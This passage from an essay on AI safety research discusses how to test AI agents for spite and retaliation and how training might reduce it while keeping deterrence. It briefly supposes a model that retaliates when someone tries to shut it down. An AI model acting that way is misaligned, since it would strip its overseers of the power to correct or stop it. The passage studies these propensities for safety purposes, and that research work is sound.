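Researchers then state which features of the situation should matter, and put them on a scale before they see any results. For retaliation, these might include how many rounds remain, how strong the evidence is that the harm was accidental, how much of the damage the offender has repaired, and who will hear of the punishment. They then vary one feature at a time, with enough repetitions and rewordings to account for models' sensitivity to prompts.

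Suitable disputes are hard to write. When Chan and colleagues had a language model write scenarios, human raters accepted 74 per cent of the punishment scenarios but only 34 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. A scenario that fails to create the intended incentives can make a sensible response look vindictive.

General-purpose tests do not yet measure vengefulness or readiness to retaliate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,376 test questions for 28 propensities, with ten contexts for each. The propensities include cooperativeness, competitiveness and agreeableness, but neither vengefulness nor readiness to retaliate. The paper defines cooperativeness as a preference for joint outcomes, and an agent could have that preference and still hold grudges. A language model that rated the questions without seeing their intended ranges matched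 both ends of the range in only 30.5 per cent of cases, though it came within one level at both ends in 83.2 per cent.

Researchers also want to predict behaviour in conflicts too dangerous to stage. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to estimating a material's strength without breaking it, by measuring how it behaves under safe loads. The comparison holds only if the same features drive retaliation in mild and severe disputes, because a model that forgives a late delivery may still retaliate when someone tries to shut it down. Voudouris and colleagues call finding these shared features the primary scientific challenge.

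### Discouraging spite while keeping deterrence

Developers could also try to prevent spite from forming. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes several changes to training. It targets spite because agents generally try to preserve their preferences, so a change made early in training might last even if developers failed to give the system the goals they intended.

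One proposal is to select agents by how well they perform in absolute terms, not relative to others. Developers could also reward agents for benefiting others, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove vindictive examples from human training data. They could search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it there.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants agents to remain able to punish uncooperative behaviour, but acknowledges that developers still need good tests for telling spite from appropriate punishment. Penalising all retaliation would be a poor substitute for such tests because it could produce an agent that never responds to uncooperative behaviour.

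Ordinary training may also fail to correct harsh punishment. If every agent in training uses grim trigger and the threat works, nobody defects, so nobody is punished. The severity of the punishment appears only when an agent meets a partner who defects by mistake. To correct it in training, developers would have to make some partners defect and then return to cooperation, and penalise agents that kept punishing them.

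According to the proposal, one drawback is that an AI system with good aims might get worse deals from competitors who see it as less spiteful. The proposal gives two reasons to expect this effect to be small: competitors may be unable to observe how spiteful a system is, or they may already have committed to a course of action. Its conclusion is that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

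This reply is in tension with one of the paper's explanations of how spite could arise, which is that training might favour spite because it makes threats credible, as anger does for Frank's briefcase owner. If so, removing spite may weaken deterrence, but only if competitors can recognise it, since spite they cannot recognise deters nobody.

Worse deals may still be acceptable if they come with fewer conflicts. Suppose two agents bargain over 100 points and get nothing if they fight. A spiteful agent gets 50 points from each settlement but fights 10 per cent of the time, so it averages 45. An agent that fights only 2 per cent of the time does better if it gets at least 46 points from each settlement. If each fight also destroys 100 points of the agent's other assets, the less spiteful agent needs only 38 points per settlement to do better.

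A developer might avoid some of the loss by making the agent's threats credible without spite. It could publish a rule under which the agent retaliates in proportion to the harm and stops when the other side makes amends, and let outsiders test whether the agent follows it. Competitors would also need assurance that the developer could not quietly change the rule when retaliating began to hurt its own interests.
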